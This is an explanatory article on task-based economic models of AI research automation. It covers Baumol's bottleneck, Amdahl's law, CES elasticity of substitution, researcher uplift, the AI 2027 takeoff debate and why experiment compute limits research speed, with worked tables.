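# Task-based models of automated AI research, with computing power as the bottleneck

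## AI research as a set of tasks, and Baumol's bottleneck

Task-based models of AI research divide the work of improving AI systems into separate steps and calculate how much faster the whole process goes when AI speeds up or takes over some of them. Economists developed the method to study automation in the wider economy, and researchers now apply it to AI laboratories. AI companies use their own systems to build the next ones, so progress could become self-reinforcing if better systems do more of the research and that research produces better systems. How far this goes depends heavily on the steps that AI fails to speed up. Running experiments is probably the main bottleneck, because it requires many scarce and expensive chips no matter how quickly someone writes the code.

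Experts disagree about where this leads. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards very high automation or a slower rise that levels off early. The two groups started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data might not settle their disagreement. Building a task model at least requires writing such assumptions down.

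### The steps of a research project

A small team at an AI company might suspect that a language model would learn more from the same text if the hardest material came last. The team first has to choose this idea over a dozen others, which takes human time for reading, argument and judgement. If the team has an AI system act as an automated researcher and propose and rank ideas, this step also uses inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model.

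Next, an engineer changes the code that feeds text to the model, fixes the bugs, and runs it on a few chips to check that nothing crashes. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, can now do much of this work, replacing human hours with inference compute.

The team runs the experiment by training several small models with the new ordering and several with the old one, perhaps at three or four sizes, to see whether the gain holds up as models grow. This step uses experiment compute, the computing power for research experiments, and lasts as long as the chips take to train the models. People need to do little beyond watching for failures. The team then compares the models, checks whether the difference could be chance, and decides what to try next. This analysis again takes human time or inference compute, plus a modest amount of experiment compute for further tests.

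AI is used more in some of these steps than in others. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

A task here is any step of research that AI can speed up or automate separately from the others. The task speed-up is how many times more of the task gets done per hour of work with AI than without it. An agent that runs an experiment may save the engineer a day of supervision without reducing the amount of computation the experiment needs.

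### Baumol's effect

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol worked out what happens when some activities improve quickly and others hardly at all. The idea came from a study of theatre, opera, music and dance. Baumol and Bowen (1966) wrote in *Performing Arts* that in live performance the performer's labour is itself the end product, so little of it can be saved.

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, compares a horn quintet with the manufacture of air conditioners. A half-hour performance by five players takes two and a half hours of labour, and trying to reduce that would alarm critics and audiences. Buyers of air conditioners don't know or care how much labour went into them, so manufacturers can keep reducing it. Musicians and factory workers are hired from the same labour market, so rising factory productivity pushes up wages for both. Factories can offset the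 higher wages with higher output, but the quintet can't, so the cost of a concert keeps rising relative to the cost of an air conditioner even though the musicians are no less efficient than before.

Baumol then considered what happens if people keep wanting both products in the same proportions. Workers must move steadily into the stagnant activity, since the progressive one needs fewer and fewer of them. If factory productivity grows by 2 percent a year, concert productivity stays flat, and half of all workers start in each, Baumol's formula gives initial growth in total output of 1 percent a year. By the time factory productivity has risen ninefold, nine workers in ten perform concerts. Total output then grows by only 0.2 percent a year because the factories, though still improving as fast as before, have become a small part of the economy.

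This growing weight of the activities whose productivity rises least is the Baumol effect. The fall in growth depends on those fixed proportions. Where buyers can easily do without the stagnant product, Baumol expected its production to shrink or become a luxury trade, as had happened with hand-worked furniture. Sometimes a close substitute appears, as when recordings and broadcasts multiplied the audience for a single performance. A laboratory might similarly run fewer experiments or find ways to learn the same thing with less computing power. Baumol's activities were stagnant because people had to do them, whereas the slow step in AI research may be the one in which people do the least.

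### From the concert hall to task models

A task model divides the economy more finely than Baumol's two sectors, into many tasks that machines can take over one at a time. *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998), an early and influential version, studies inventions that reduce the need for labour but raise the need for capital (machines, buildings and equipment). Producers adopt such inventions only in countries where productivity is already high, and adoption then widens the gap between rich and poor countries.

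Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, restated this model in a simple form. Labour performs each task until it is automated, and capital performs it afterwards. Better technology raises growth more when capital performs more of the tasks, because the extra output pays for extra machines, which produce more output still. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, long-run growth in output per worker is 1.5 percent a year with a third of the tasks automated and 2 percent with half. The model fits the historical record badly, because automation continued throughout the twentieth century while growth rates and capital's share of income stayed roughly stable in the United States.

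Aghion and colleagues fixed the model by adding Baumol's bottleneck. They assumed that tasks depend on one another, so the least productive ones limit total output. Automation then has two opposing effects on capital's share of income. Machines perform more tasks, which raises the share, but the price of what they make falls, which lowers it. In one of their simulations, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated every year, until machines perform nearly all tasks. Capital's share still levels off at about a third, and the people doing the last few tasks earn the other two thirds.

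They next applied the same reasoning to the production of ideas, with research tasks such as analysing data, solving equations and sequencing genomes. If machines take over some of these tasks and automation then stops, researchers can concentrate on the rest and produce more ideas. But as machines become more plentiful, the number of researchers becomes the limit again, so automation brings only a one-time gain. Growth increases permanently only if automation continues, so that the same number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines take over every research task, growth in the model can accelerate without bound, provided that earlier ideas make later ones sufficiently easier to find.

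In their account, even full automation leaves a bottleneck if one essential task barely improves. They imagined a superintelligence that makes productivity infinite in some tasks but cannot do so in the rest, so that output depends entirely on the rest. They compared computers, which had become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, with power plants, which had made modest gains and cannot improve much further because of the laws of thermodynamics. Economic growth did not accelerate over those decades. This argument matters more for AI research than the one about scarce researchers, because it holds even with no human left in the process. The slow task can be physical, such as a computation that needs a certain number of chips for a certain number of days.

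Later work has mostly kept this structure. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to economic history and attributed around half of past growth to automation, according to a summary of their talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argued that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. His example is matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, although a person still decides which matrix to invert.

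*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) contrasts these papers with a 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors, which has the same ingredients but in which explosive growth remains possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The Baumol effect therefore does not rule out an acceleration. The outcome depends on how fast further tasks are automated and how much the remaining tasks slow progress, which in turn depends on how much the tasks depend on one another.

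### Complements, substitutes and misleading averages

Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one can readily make up for less of the other, and complements when it cannot. Two makes of chip that run the same program are close substitutes. A program and the chips to run it on are complements, because a laboratory with no free chips learns nothing from having another program. Most cases lie somewhere in between, and economists use the elasticity of substitution (σ) to measure how easily one input can replace the other. It is 0 when no replacement is possible, below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. A standard formula, the CES function, uses this elasticity to predict total output.

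When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, inputs are strong complements, and if they grow at different speeds, output growth converges to that of the slowest input. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call this result the Baumol condition. When the elasticity is above 1, inputs are substitutes, so the fastest-growing input comes to dominate and a shortage of the other hardly matters.

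Because the tasks are complementary, it is also wrong to take an ordinary average of their speed-ups. The project on text ordering can serve as an example, with invented figures and the assumption that its steps follow one after another.

| Step | Days without AI | Task speed-up | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the idea | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Writing the code | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Running the experiment | 8 | 1 | 8.0 |
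| Analysing the result | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Whole project | 20 | | 10.2 |

The plain average of the four speed-ups is 4.5, and the average weighted by each step's original days is 5.1, but the project goes only about twice as fast. If AI wrote the code a thousand times faster instead of ten times, the plain average would rise to 252, but the project would still take more than nine days, because coding originally took eight days and speeding it up can't save more than that. With AI, the experiment's share of the total time rises from 40 percent to 78 percent, which is the Baumol effect within a single project.

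The correct way to average the task speed-ups depends on how strongly the tasks need one another. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research in any field. In his model, AI's effect depends on three things: the share of tasks that AI can perform, AI's productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Jones combines the productivities into one index, a mean whose type depends on the strength of the bottlenecks. It is close to the geometric mean when bottlenecks are weak and becomes the harmonic mean when they are strongest, which amounts to adding up the days as the table does. For the figures above, weighted by days, the geometric mean is 3.2 and the harmonic mean is 2.0. Someone who knew every task speed-up exactly could therefore still overestimate the project's speed-up by more than half if they didn't know whether more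 code and analysis could replace some of the experiment.

The table doesn't account for the fact that researchers usually start another project during the eight days an experiment runs. This helps only if there are free chips for the other project too, so the supply of computing power, not the length of any one run, limits the laboratory as a whole.

### Researcher uplift, research speed and capabilities progress

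A statement that AI makes AI research "three times faster" can refer to a task speed-up or to one of three broader quantities. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues described, a successful machine-learning researcher gave an example of a task speed-up, saying that on well-chosen tasks AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken hours.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises the useful output of research labour, with experiment compute held fixed. An uplift of five means that staff using AI tools do as much thinking, coding and analysis as five times as many people would without them. The figure does not measure whether the laboratory has enough chips to make use of the extra work.

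Research speed is how fast the laboratory finds improvements to its algorithms, relative to how fast it would without AI. An algorithm here means any method for building or training a model, which includes training recipes but not larger computers. If experiments are a bottleneck task, research speed rises by less than researcher uplift. A staff with an uplift of five can design five times as many experiments, but the same chips will run about as many as before, so the laboratory gains mainly by choosing and designing its experiments better.

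Progress in AI capabilities, meaning what the finished models can do, depends on both research speed and training compute, the computing power that goes into training the models a company means to use or sell. Suppose half of a year's progress comes from better algorithms and half from larger training runs. If research speed doubles and training compute grows as before, progress is one and a half times as fast. Conversely, a company that opens a large new data centre may release a much better model in a year when AI has not sped up its research at all. A jump in capabilities is therefore weak evidence about research speed, and even weaker evidence about researcher uplift.

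## From faster tasks to faster research

If a laboratory has all the chips it could use, only its researchers' working hours limit its research, and researcher uplift and research speed are the same number. That number depends on each task's time share (s, the fraction of research time the task took before AI) and task speed-up (g). It also depends on how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another, which nearly doubles the number in the example below.

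### Amdahl's law

In a hypothetical laboratory, researchers spent 20 percent of their time choosing ideas, 40 percent coding, 20 percent running experiments and 20 percent analysing results before AI. AI makes choosing ideas 2 times faster, coding 20 times faster and analysis 5 times faster. It does not speed up running experiments, which here means the time people spend launching jobs, watching them and restarting the ones that fail.

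If the researchers go on doing the same work in the same proportions, what used to take 100 hours now takes 10 hours of choosing ideas, 2 of coding, 20 of running experiments and 4 of analysis. That makes 36 hours, so research goes 2.8 times as fast. In general each task takes s/g of the old total, which gives

speed = 1 / Σ(s/g)

where Σ means adding up over all the tasks.

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued for machines with one fast processor over machines with many. Some part of a program has to run in sequence, and extra processors don't shorten it. If that part takes a tenth of the time, no number of processors can make the program more than ten times as fast. The invented laboratory has a similar limit. Even if AI made every other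 task instantaneous, running experiments would still take 20 of the original 100 hours, so research could never go more than five times as fast.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the law to chip design. If drafting a change takes a fifth of the time and AI makes drafting 20 times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.235 times as fast. The paper also warns against adding up times when steps overlap, because finishing a draft early saves no time if it has to wait for the same review. Overlap matters less for the laboratory here, because the formula counts hours of work, not calendar days.

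### When researchers can change the mix of work

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of research tasks, so the laboratory does 2.8 times as much of every task. But when writing code becomes 20 times faster and running experiments does not, researchers have a reason to change the mix. They might write extra checks that catch bad ideas before running an experiment, or collect more measurements from each run. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) uses the CES function to calculate the gain for two tasks, and the same method works for any number of tasks.

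Write t for the fraction of working time that goes to a task and a for the amount of it that people do per hour, so that the amount done is q = a·t. The CES function combines these amounts into research output Y:

Y = [Σ w·q^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here w is a weight for how much the research depends on the task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The researchers divide their time so as to make Y as large as possible. At the best division, one more minute adds the same amount to output whichever task gets it, since otherwise they could gain by moving a minute from one task to another. The extra output from a minute on a task is proportional to w·a^((σ−1)/σ)·t^(−1/σ). Setting this equal across tasks makes t proportional to w^σ·a^(σ−1), and putting those times back into the CES function gives

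Y = [Σ w^σ·a^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

Each task's term, as a fraction of the whole sum, equals the fraction of time the task gets, which before AI was s. AI multiplies a by g and so multiplies the task's term by g^(σ−1). Dividing output with AI by output without it leaves

U = [Σ s·g^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

where U is researcher uplift. The weights and the original productivities have dropped out, so someone who knows the old time shares and the speed-ups needs only σ. A task's new share of time is s·g^(σ−1) divided by the sum of that expression over all tasks. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, applied the formula to AI researchers in 2026, with coding as one task and everything else as the other.

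When σ is 0, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes 1/Σ(s/g), which is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the result approaches the product of all the speed-ups, each raised to the power of its time share. The invented laboratory then looks like this:

| Task | Time share before AI | Task speed-up | New share, σ = 0 | New share, σ = 0.5 | New share, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | 20% | 2 | 28% | 27% | 20% |
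| Coding | 40% | 20 | 6% | 17% | 40% |
| Running experiments | 20% | 1 | 56% | 38% | 20% |
| Analysing results | 20% | 5 | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Research speed | | | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.3 |

The Baumol effect is strongest at σ = 0, where the share of time researchers spend running experiments grows from a fifth to more than half. At σ = 1 the effect disappears, and researchers divide their time as they did before AI.

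The amount of work behind these shares also differs. At σ = 0.5 the laboratory writes 8.6 times as much code as it did without AI but runs only 1.9 times as many experiments. At σ = 1 it writes 20 times as much code and runs the same number of experiments, yet its research goes 5.3 times as fast. Assuming σ = 1 therefore means assuming that better ideas, more code and more analysis can get about five times as much out of the same number of experiments. That may be true of some research, but it's a strong assumption and easy to miss in the formula.

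The elasticity also affects which improvements matter most. If AI doubles coding speed again, from 20 times to 40 times, research speed rises by 3 percent at σ = 0, 11 percent at σ = 0.5 and 32 percent at σ = 1. Running experiments a tenth faster would raise it by 5, 4 and 2 percent respectively. When tasks are strongly complementary, a laboratory therefore gains more from a small speedup in experiments than from a large one in coding.

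### Ceilings

When σ is below 1 and a task becomes instantaneous, its term in the sum falls to zero. If this happens to every task except one, which has time share s and never speeds up, research speed approaches a ceiling of

s^(−1/(1−σ))

For the invented laboratory, where running experiments has a share of 20 percent, the ceiling is 5 at σ = 0 and 25 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but progress on the other tasks still brings a less than proportional gain.

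The higher ceiling is much harder to approach. If AI made the other three tasks 100 times faster, the laboratory would reach a research speed of 4.8 at σ = 0, close to its ceiling of 5. At σ = 0.5 it would reach about 13, roughly half its ceiling, and the tasks would have to become about 5,500 times faster for it to reach nine-tenths. A modest difference in σ can therefore matter a great deal when speed-ups are very large, even if it matters little at today's speed-ups. In Cunningham's calculations, making a task that takes half of people's time 1.1 times faster raises output by about 5 percent at any σ between 0 and 2.

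### Old tasks, new tasks and value

The gain is hard to measure because people change which tasks they do once they have AI. METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster people could do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times faster they do their present work than they could without AI. Uplift in value is how many times as much useful output they produce with AI, which the CES formula calculates.

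In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time needed for code, and the engineer writes eight pieces of code and four documents in a day. With AI, the original work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33 percent. The new work takes eight hours but would have taken twelve without AI, a gain of 50 percent. The gain in value is between these two figures, and is 41 percent if σ is 1.

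For the invented laboratory at σ = 0.5, the three figures are 2.8 for old tasks, 3.7 for value and 5.2 for new tasks. Amdahl's law gives the uplift on old tasks, which is the least that people gain when they are free to change the mix. Uplift on new tasks is the arithmetic mean of the speed-ups, weighted by the new time shares, which computer scientists call Gustafson's law. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) explains that Amdahl kept the split of the work fixed as the machine grew, while Gustafson let the workload grow with it.

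Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that value always lies between the other two if people divide their time as well as possible and doing twice as much of everything doubles the value. Real researchers may not meet these conditions. METR points out that people act on the speed-ups they believe they get, and that large enough mistakes in those beliefs could reverse the order.

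The gap between the speed-up on new tasks and the gain in value is widest for what Cunningham and Whitfill call Cadillac tasks, which people take up only because AI has made them quick. One of the two had begun using AI to build personal apps that would otherwise have taken months of effort. This is an enormous speed-up on the new-task measure, but he had written almost no such software before, which suggests that he didn't value it much. A laboratory that asks its staff how long this week's work would have taken without AI will tend to get answers inflated in this way.

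Time shares cause a similar problem, because s has to be the share from before AI. Cunningham considers a task that takes 10 percent of people's time and goes 5 times faster. At σ = 0, output rises by 8.7 percent if 10 percent is the share before AI, but by 40 percent if it is today's share, since the task must have taken more than a third of people's time before. Someone who knew both shares and the speed-up could calculate σ.

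The speed-up must also hold for the whole task, not just for the parts people choose to give to AI. If coding in the invented laboratory actually consists of two equal halves, one 20 times faster and the other only 2 times faster, research speed is 2.2 instead of 2.8 at σ = 0, and 2.6 instead of 3.7 at σ = 0.5. METR makes this objection to estimates that apply speed-ups from chatbot conversations to entire categories of office work.

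### Does Amdahl's law limit automated research?

The best-known debate about this concerns AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within months. In *Takeoff Forecast*, which supplied the scenario's numbers, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that an AI able to do all of a laboratory's coding would make progress in algorithms 5 times as fast, and that one able to do the best researcher's whole job would make it 25 times as fast. For the next two levels of capability, they estimated 250 and 2,000 times. They replaced this model with a new one in December 2025, but the debate doesn't depend on the original model's dates.

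The software engineer Steve Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, objected that such speeds require AI to accelerate almost everything. Besides running experiments, people collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test models for safety, and the work is becoming more varied as models grow more complex. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. In a later comment, Newman imagined 200 activities that each take at least 0.1 percent of the work. If AI is hardly better than people at ten of them, those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, and research can go at most 100 times as fast.

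The limit of 100 assumes σ = 0. At σ = 0.5, the limit for a 1 percent share is 10,000. The next table gives the largest share of the original work that could stay at human speed if AI made everything else instantaneous.

| Research speed | Share at human speed, σ = 0 | Share at human speed, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 45% |
| 25 | 4% | 20% |
| 250 | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 2.2% |

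With fixed proportions, Newman is right that a speed of 2,000 leaves practically no room for a lagging task. Moderate substitution leaves only a little.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in the comments on Newman's post with an example from pure mathematics. If the thousand best mathematicians each had a billion digital copies, all thinking a thousand times faster than people, Greenblatt expects that mathematics would advance more than a thousand times as fast, even though it too consists of many different activities. AI 2027 defines its superhuman AI researcher as at least as good as the best human researchers, 30 times faster and 30 times as numerous. Such a system does every task faster than humans do, so Greenblatt thinks any case for a low limit on the speedup has to be based on computing power.

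The formula supports the step from faster tasks to faster research, because U is a kind of average of the task speed-ups and so can never be lower than the smallest, whatever σ is. If AI does every task at least 30 times faster, research limited only by labour goes at least 30 times as fast. Greenblatt corrected Newman's example in the same way. If AI is no better than people at the ten lagging activities but does them 30 times faster, the ceiling rises from 100 to 3,000. Newman accepted the point and said the objection had rested mainly on a misreading of how broad the milestones were. The remaining dispute was over how long it would take to build an AI without weak spots, and how much a system that still had some could speed up research.

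For that intermediate period, Newman's premise that some activities lag seems right. The UK AI Security Institute reported that people still set research priorities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of research at the company that makes Claude, describes human code review as a new bottleneck now that AI writes so much code. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on what slows AI's improvement of itself, argues that AI can automate too narrow a range of research.

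These observations don't show that the same activities will always lag. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) comes closer to a general argument. It assumes that a fraction of any piece of work is new, that only human thinking can do that part, and that extra agents can't shorten it. It then derives Amdahl's law from this assumption, and its simulations check only that the consequences follow. An AI that handled new problems well would make the assumption false, and even the slowest task would then not have to go at human speed.

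Newman also has to assume that progress on other tasks can't make up for the lagging ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already argued against this with the example of an AI that is much better than people at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out. If carrying them out took half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law would cap the speedup at 2, but much better choices could still more than double progress. In effect, they multiply the gain in speed by a factor for quality. If researchers in the invented laboratory learned three times as much from every experiment, research speed at σ = 0 would be 8.3, well above the ceiling of 5, because that ceiling limits how much work people do, not how much they learn from it.

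Newman replied that progress is not simply the product of two such factors, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late. The reply is partly convincing for activities that have little to do with experiments. A laboratory still has to clean data and complete safety evaluations, however good its experiments are. Kwa estimated from one company's code output that σ between coding and other research work is at least 0.5, but even that is little evidence about whether a laboratory could manage with less of one particular activity.

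Kokotajlo and Lifland also allowed for bottlenecks. They guessed that coding 100 times faster would make research only about 5 times as fast, partly because researchers could then use their chips better. If coding takes 40 percent of the time and no other task speeds up, the CES formula gives a research speedup of 1.7 at σ = 0, 2.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.3 at σ = 1. A speedup of 5 requires σ of about 0.9, so with these time shares their guess already implies substantial substitution between tasks.

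Greenblatt assumes that the AI is at least as good as people at everything. This is true by definition once the milestone is reached, so it doesn't help predict when that will happen. Eli Lifland, who also replied to Newman, expects automation to be less uneven than Newman does, which would shorten the period in which AI has serious weak spots. The formula can't determine whether Lifland's forecast is right.

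The premise that AI will also be faster at every task needs more care, because making workers faster is not equivalent to adding more of them. A researcher who thinks 30 times faster can finish a long chain of reasoning 30 times sooner, but 30 researchers at normal speed may not be able to divide it up. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that 30 times as many AI researchers would speed up progress only about threefold. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that a shortage of researchers and other inputs has usually held technology back more than difficulty in dividing the work. But if automation makes those inputs grow extremely quickly, methods for coordinating many agents may matter much more.

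Limits other than computing power could therefore remain. Some tasks take time because they depend on people outside the laboratory, such as those who rate a model's answers or supply new data. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect synthetic data to ease the shortage of new data. A company might also choose to keep a task at human speed by requiring a person to approve important changes, even after AI had become the better reviewer. Greenblatt partly allowed for such limits by restricting the claim to work with no bottleneck in its environment. Pure mathematics nearly meets that condition, but AI research does not, because researchers learn from experiments that take time to compute however fast anyone thinks.

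## Tasks limited by computing power rather than by people

So far, running experiments in the invented laboratory has meant the human work of launching jobs, watching them and restarting the ones that fail. An AI agent can take over much of this, but chips still have to do the computation. A task is compute-bound when its output rises with more chips but not with more labour. If the slowest step in research is compute-bound, the limits are tighter than those calculated so far, because a laboratory can move staff to an understaffed task but can't increase its computing power that way.

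### Slow runs and full clusters

An experiment can delay research because it takes a long time to run or because no chips are free to start it. The two delays look much the same to a researcher, but AI affects them very differently.

Suppose first that chips are plentiful and a run takes eight days, as in the project on text ordering. AI cut the human work in that project from 12 days to 2.2, so a team that starts a new project whenever it is free can begin one every 2.2 days instead of every 12. Each project still takes 10.2 days from start to finish, but the team completes 5.5 times as many because the runs can overlap. Run time does limit research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last, since ten such runs in a row take 80 days however many chips are available. Spreading a run over more chips often shortens it, but only up to a point.

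The team used to average fewer than one run in progress, and now it averages between three and four. If every team in the laboratory does the same, the cluster fills up.

Suppose the four-step laboratory has 1,000 chips and each experiment uses 100 of them for six days, so it can complete 50 experiments in a 30-day month. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, research that goes 2.8 times as fast needs 2.8 times as many experiments a month. A laboratory that ran 18 a month before AI can now run 50, which just fills the cluster. One that already ran 50 would need to run 139, which would take about 2,800 chips. With 1,000 chips, its staff can design 139 experiments a month but run only 50. If they submitted all of them, more than a thousand would be waiting after a year, and a new one would wait 21 months to start. Allowing some substitution between tasks doesn't remove the problem, because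 at σ = 0.5 the laboratory would still want to run 1.9 times as many experiments as before.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies research labour by 900. Most of the five named the run time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that there was already a backlog of experiments, so much more labour would not bring an enormous speedup. They also said that small experiments are typically limited by coding time, not computing power. The same kind of task can therefore be limited by labour at first and by computing power once AI writes the code.

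Even when a cluster is fully reserved, some of its chips may sit idle between runs, during debugging or after a job has failed. Better engineering can recover some of this time, and researchers may find ways to learn the same thing with less computation. Both raise the number of useful experiments per chip, but they require better work, since more hours of the same work do not increase the cluster's capacity.

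### The ceiling when computing power is fixed

The laboratory became 2.8 times as fast because researchers shifted time between tasks. As AI sped up coding and analysis, they spent the hours they saved on running experiments. The share of their time spent on experiments rose from 20 percent to 56 percent, so they could run 2.8 times as many. If a full cluster limits the number of experiments instead, researchers can't use the saved hours to run more. With fixed proportions between tasks, the staff finish their old work in 36 of every 100 hours, and research goes no faster than before.

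The CES function gives the ceiling for other values of σ. Count each task in units of the amount the laboratory did before AI, so that every amount q starts at 1, and let the weights w add up to 1. Research output Y then also starts at 1. Now hold the amount of experiment compute at 1 and let AI make everything else unlimited. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the terms for the unlimited tasks shrink to zero and only the term for computing power remains:

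Y = [w·1^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = w^(−σ/(1−σ))

The ceiling for a human bottleneck was s^(−1/(1−σ)), where s is the share of people's time the task used to take. In the units used here, s equals w if people divide their time optimally, so the two ceilings can be compared.

| σ | Fixed compute, w = 0.2 | Human bottleneck, w = 0.2 | Fixed compute, w = 0.5 | Human bottleneck, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
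| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 125 | 625 | 8 | 16 |

The ceiling on output is always 1/w times as high when people are the bottleneck as when computing power is. Once the other tasks take no time, staff who spent a fraction w of their time on the human bottleneck can spend all of it there, so they do 1/w times as much of that work. Output rises in proportion because everything else is unlimited. This doesn't happen when computing power is the bottleneck, because freeing staff from writing code doesn't add computing power.

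The difference is smaller at more ordinary speed-ups. Suppose AI speeds up choosing ideas, coding and analysis as much as before, but a fixed cluster now supplies the experiments, with a weight of 0.2. Research speed is then 1 instead of 2.8 at σ = 0, and 3.0 instead of 3.7 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1 it is 5.3 either way, because researchers would not have moved any time into running experiments. These figures use the same σ for every pair of inputs, whereas nested models allow it to vary.

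A weight of 0.2 is probably too low for a leading AI company. If a company buys labour and chips in the mix that yields the most research for its money, the weight of experiment compute equals the share of the research budget spent on it. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and development (R&D) compute and $2.7 billion for compute to serve customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for everything else, including all salaries. Even if a quarter of the R&D compute went to training released models, experiment compute would have cost slightly more than everything else together, which suggests a weight of at least a half. The weight could be lower if the expenses leave out pay in shares. It could be higher if chips were scarce, because a company that can't buy as many chips as it wants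 spends less on them than their usefulness would justify.

With a weight of a half and σ = 0.5, unlimited labour could only double research speed on a fixed cluster. The five researchers Forethought interviewed were more optimistic. They thought 900 times as much labour might make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with computing power still growing at its recent rate, but they stressed their uncertainty. They came from the interviewers' own professional networks and probably expected faster progress than most of their colleagues.

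Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes another guess, from a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, that ten times more compute would make the Gemini programme perhaps five times faster. With staff held fixed, the CES function reproduces this guess with a compute weight of 0.7 at σ = 1, or 0.89 at σ = 0.5. With the first pair of values, 900 times as much labour would make research 7.7 times as fast, while with the second it would make research only about 12 percent faster. The remark may have covered larger training runs as well as research, so it is a poor measure of the weight. But the calculation shows that even a correct estimate of how much extra compute would help doesn't determine how much extra labour would help.

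### AI researchers need chips too

Automated researchers run on chips, often the same kinds that run experiments, so a laboratory has to divide its chips between the two uses. The discussion so far has left this out, and Forethought's scenario avoided the question by assuming enough extra computing power for all the copies. Inference Magazine objects to forecasts in which millions of automated researchers run on the cluster that trained them, because the company would then have no computing power left to train their successor. It argues that a laboratory short of computing power for experiments should run no copies unless their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers.

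A small model shows when this is right. Take a laboratory whose chips all run experiments, give labour and experiment compute a weight of a half each, and set σ at 0.5. Let k be the amount of research work AI would do if it had the entire cluster, measured in multiples of what the human staff do. If the laboratory gives AI researchers a fraction x of the chips, labour rises from 1 to 1 + kx and experiment compute falls from 1 to 1 − x. Research speed is then

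speed = 1 / [0.5/(1 + kx) + 0.5/(1 − x)]

The laboratory should keep moving chips to AI researchers until one more chip would add the same amount to research in either use. That happens at x = (√k − 1)/(k + √k), which gives the following results.

| Work AI could do with the whole cluster (k) | Best share of chips for AI researchers | Research labour | Experiment compute | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
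| 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 17% | 1.7 | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| 25 | 13% | 4.3 | 0.87 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 8% | 9.2 | 0.92 | 1.67 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99 | 0.99 | 1.96 |

Running no copies is best when k is 1 or less. It is also best at σ = 0 if labour and chips were already in balance, because extra labour then adds nothing and every chip taken from experiments slows research. Inference Magazine's rule therefore suits a laboratory that already has as many good ideas and as much finished code as its cluster can use. If labour can partly substitute for chips, the choice depends on how much useful work the copies do per chip. A system whose ideas are no better than the staff's can still be worth running if it uses few enough chips, because it can also write code, check results and stop bad runs early.

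As AI researchers need fewer chips, the best share of the cluster to give them rises at first and then falls. When they need very few, a small share supplies nearly all the labour that the remaining experiments can use. Too large a share can slow research. At k = 100, a laboratory that gave half its chips to AI researchers would have 51 times as much labour but half as many experiments, and its research would be slightly slower than without AI.

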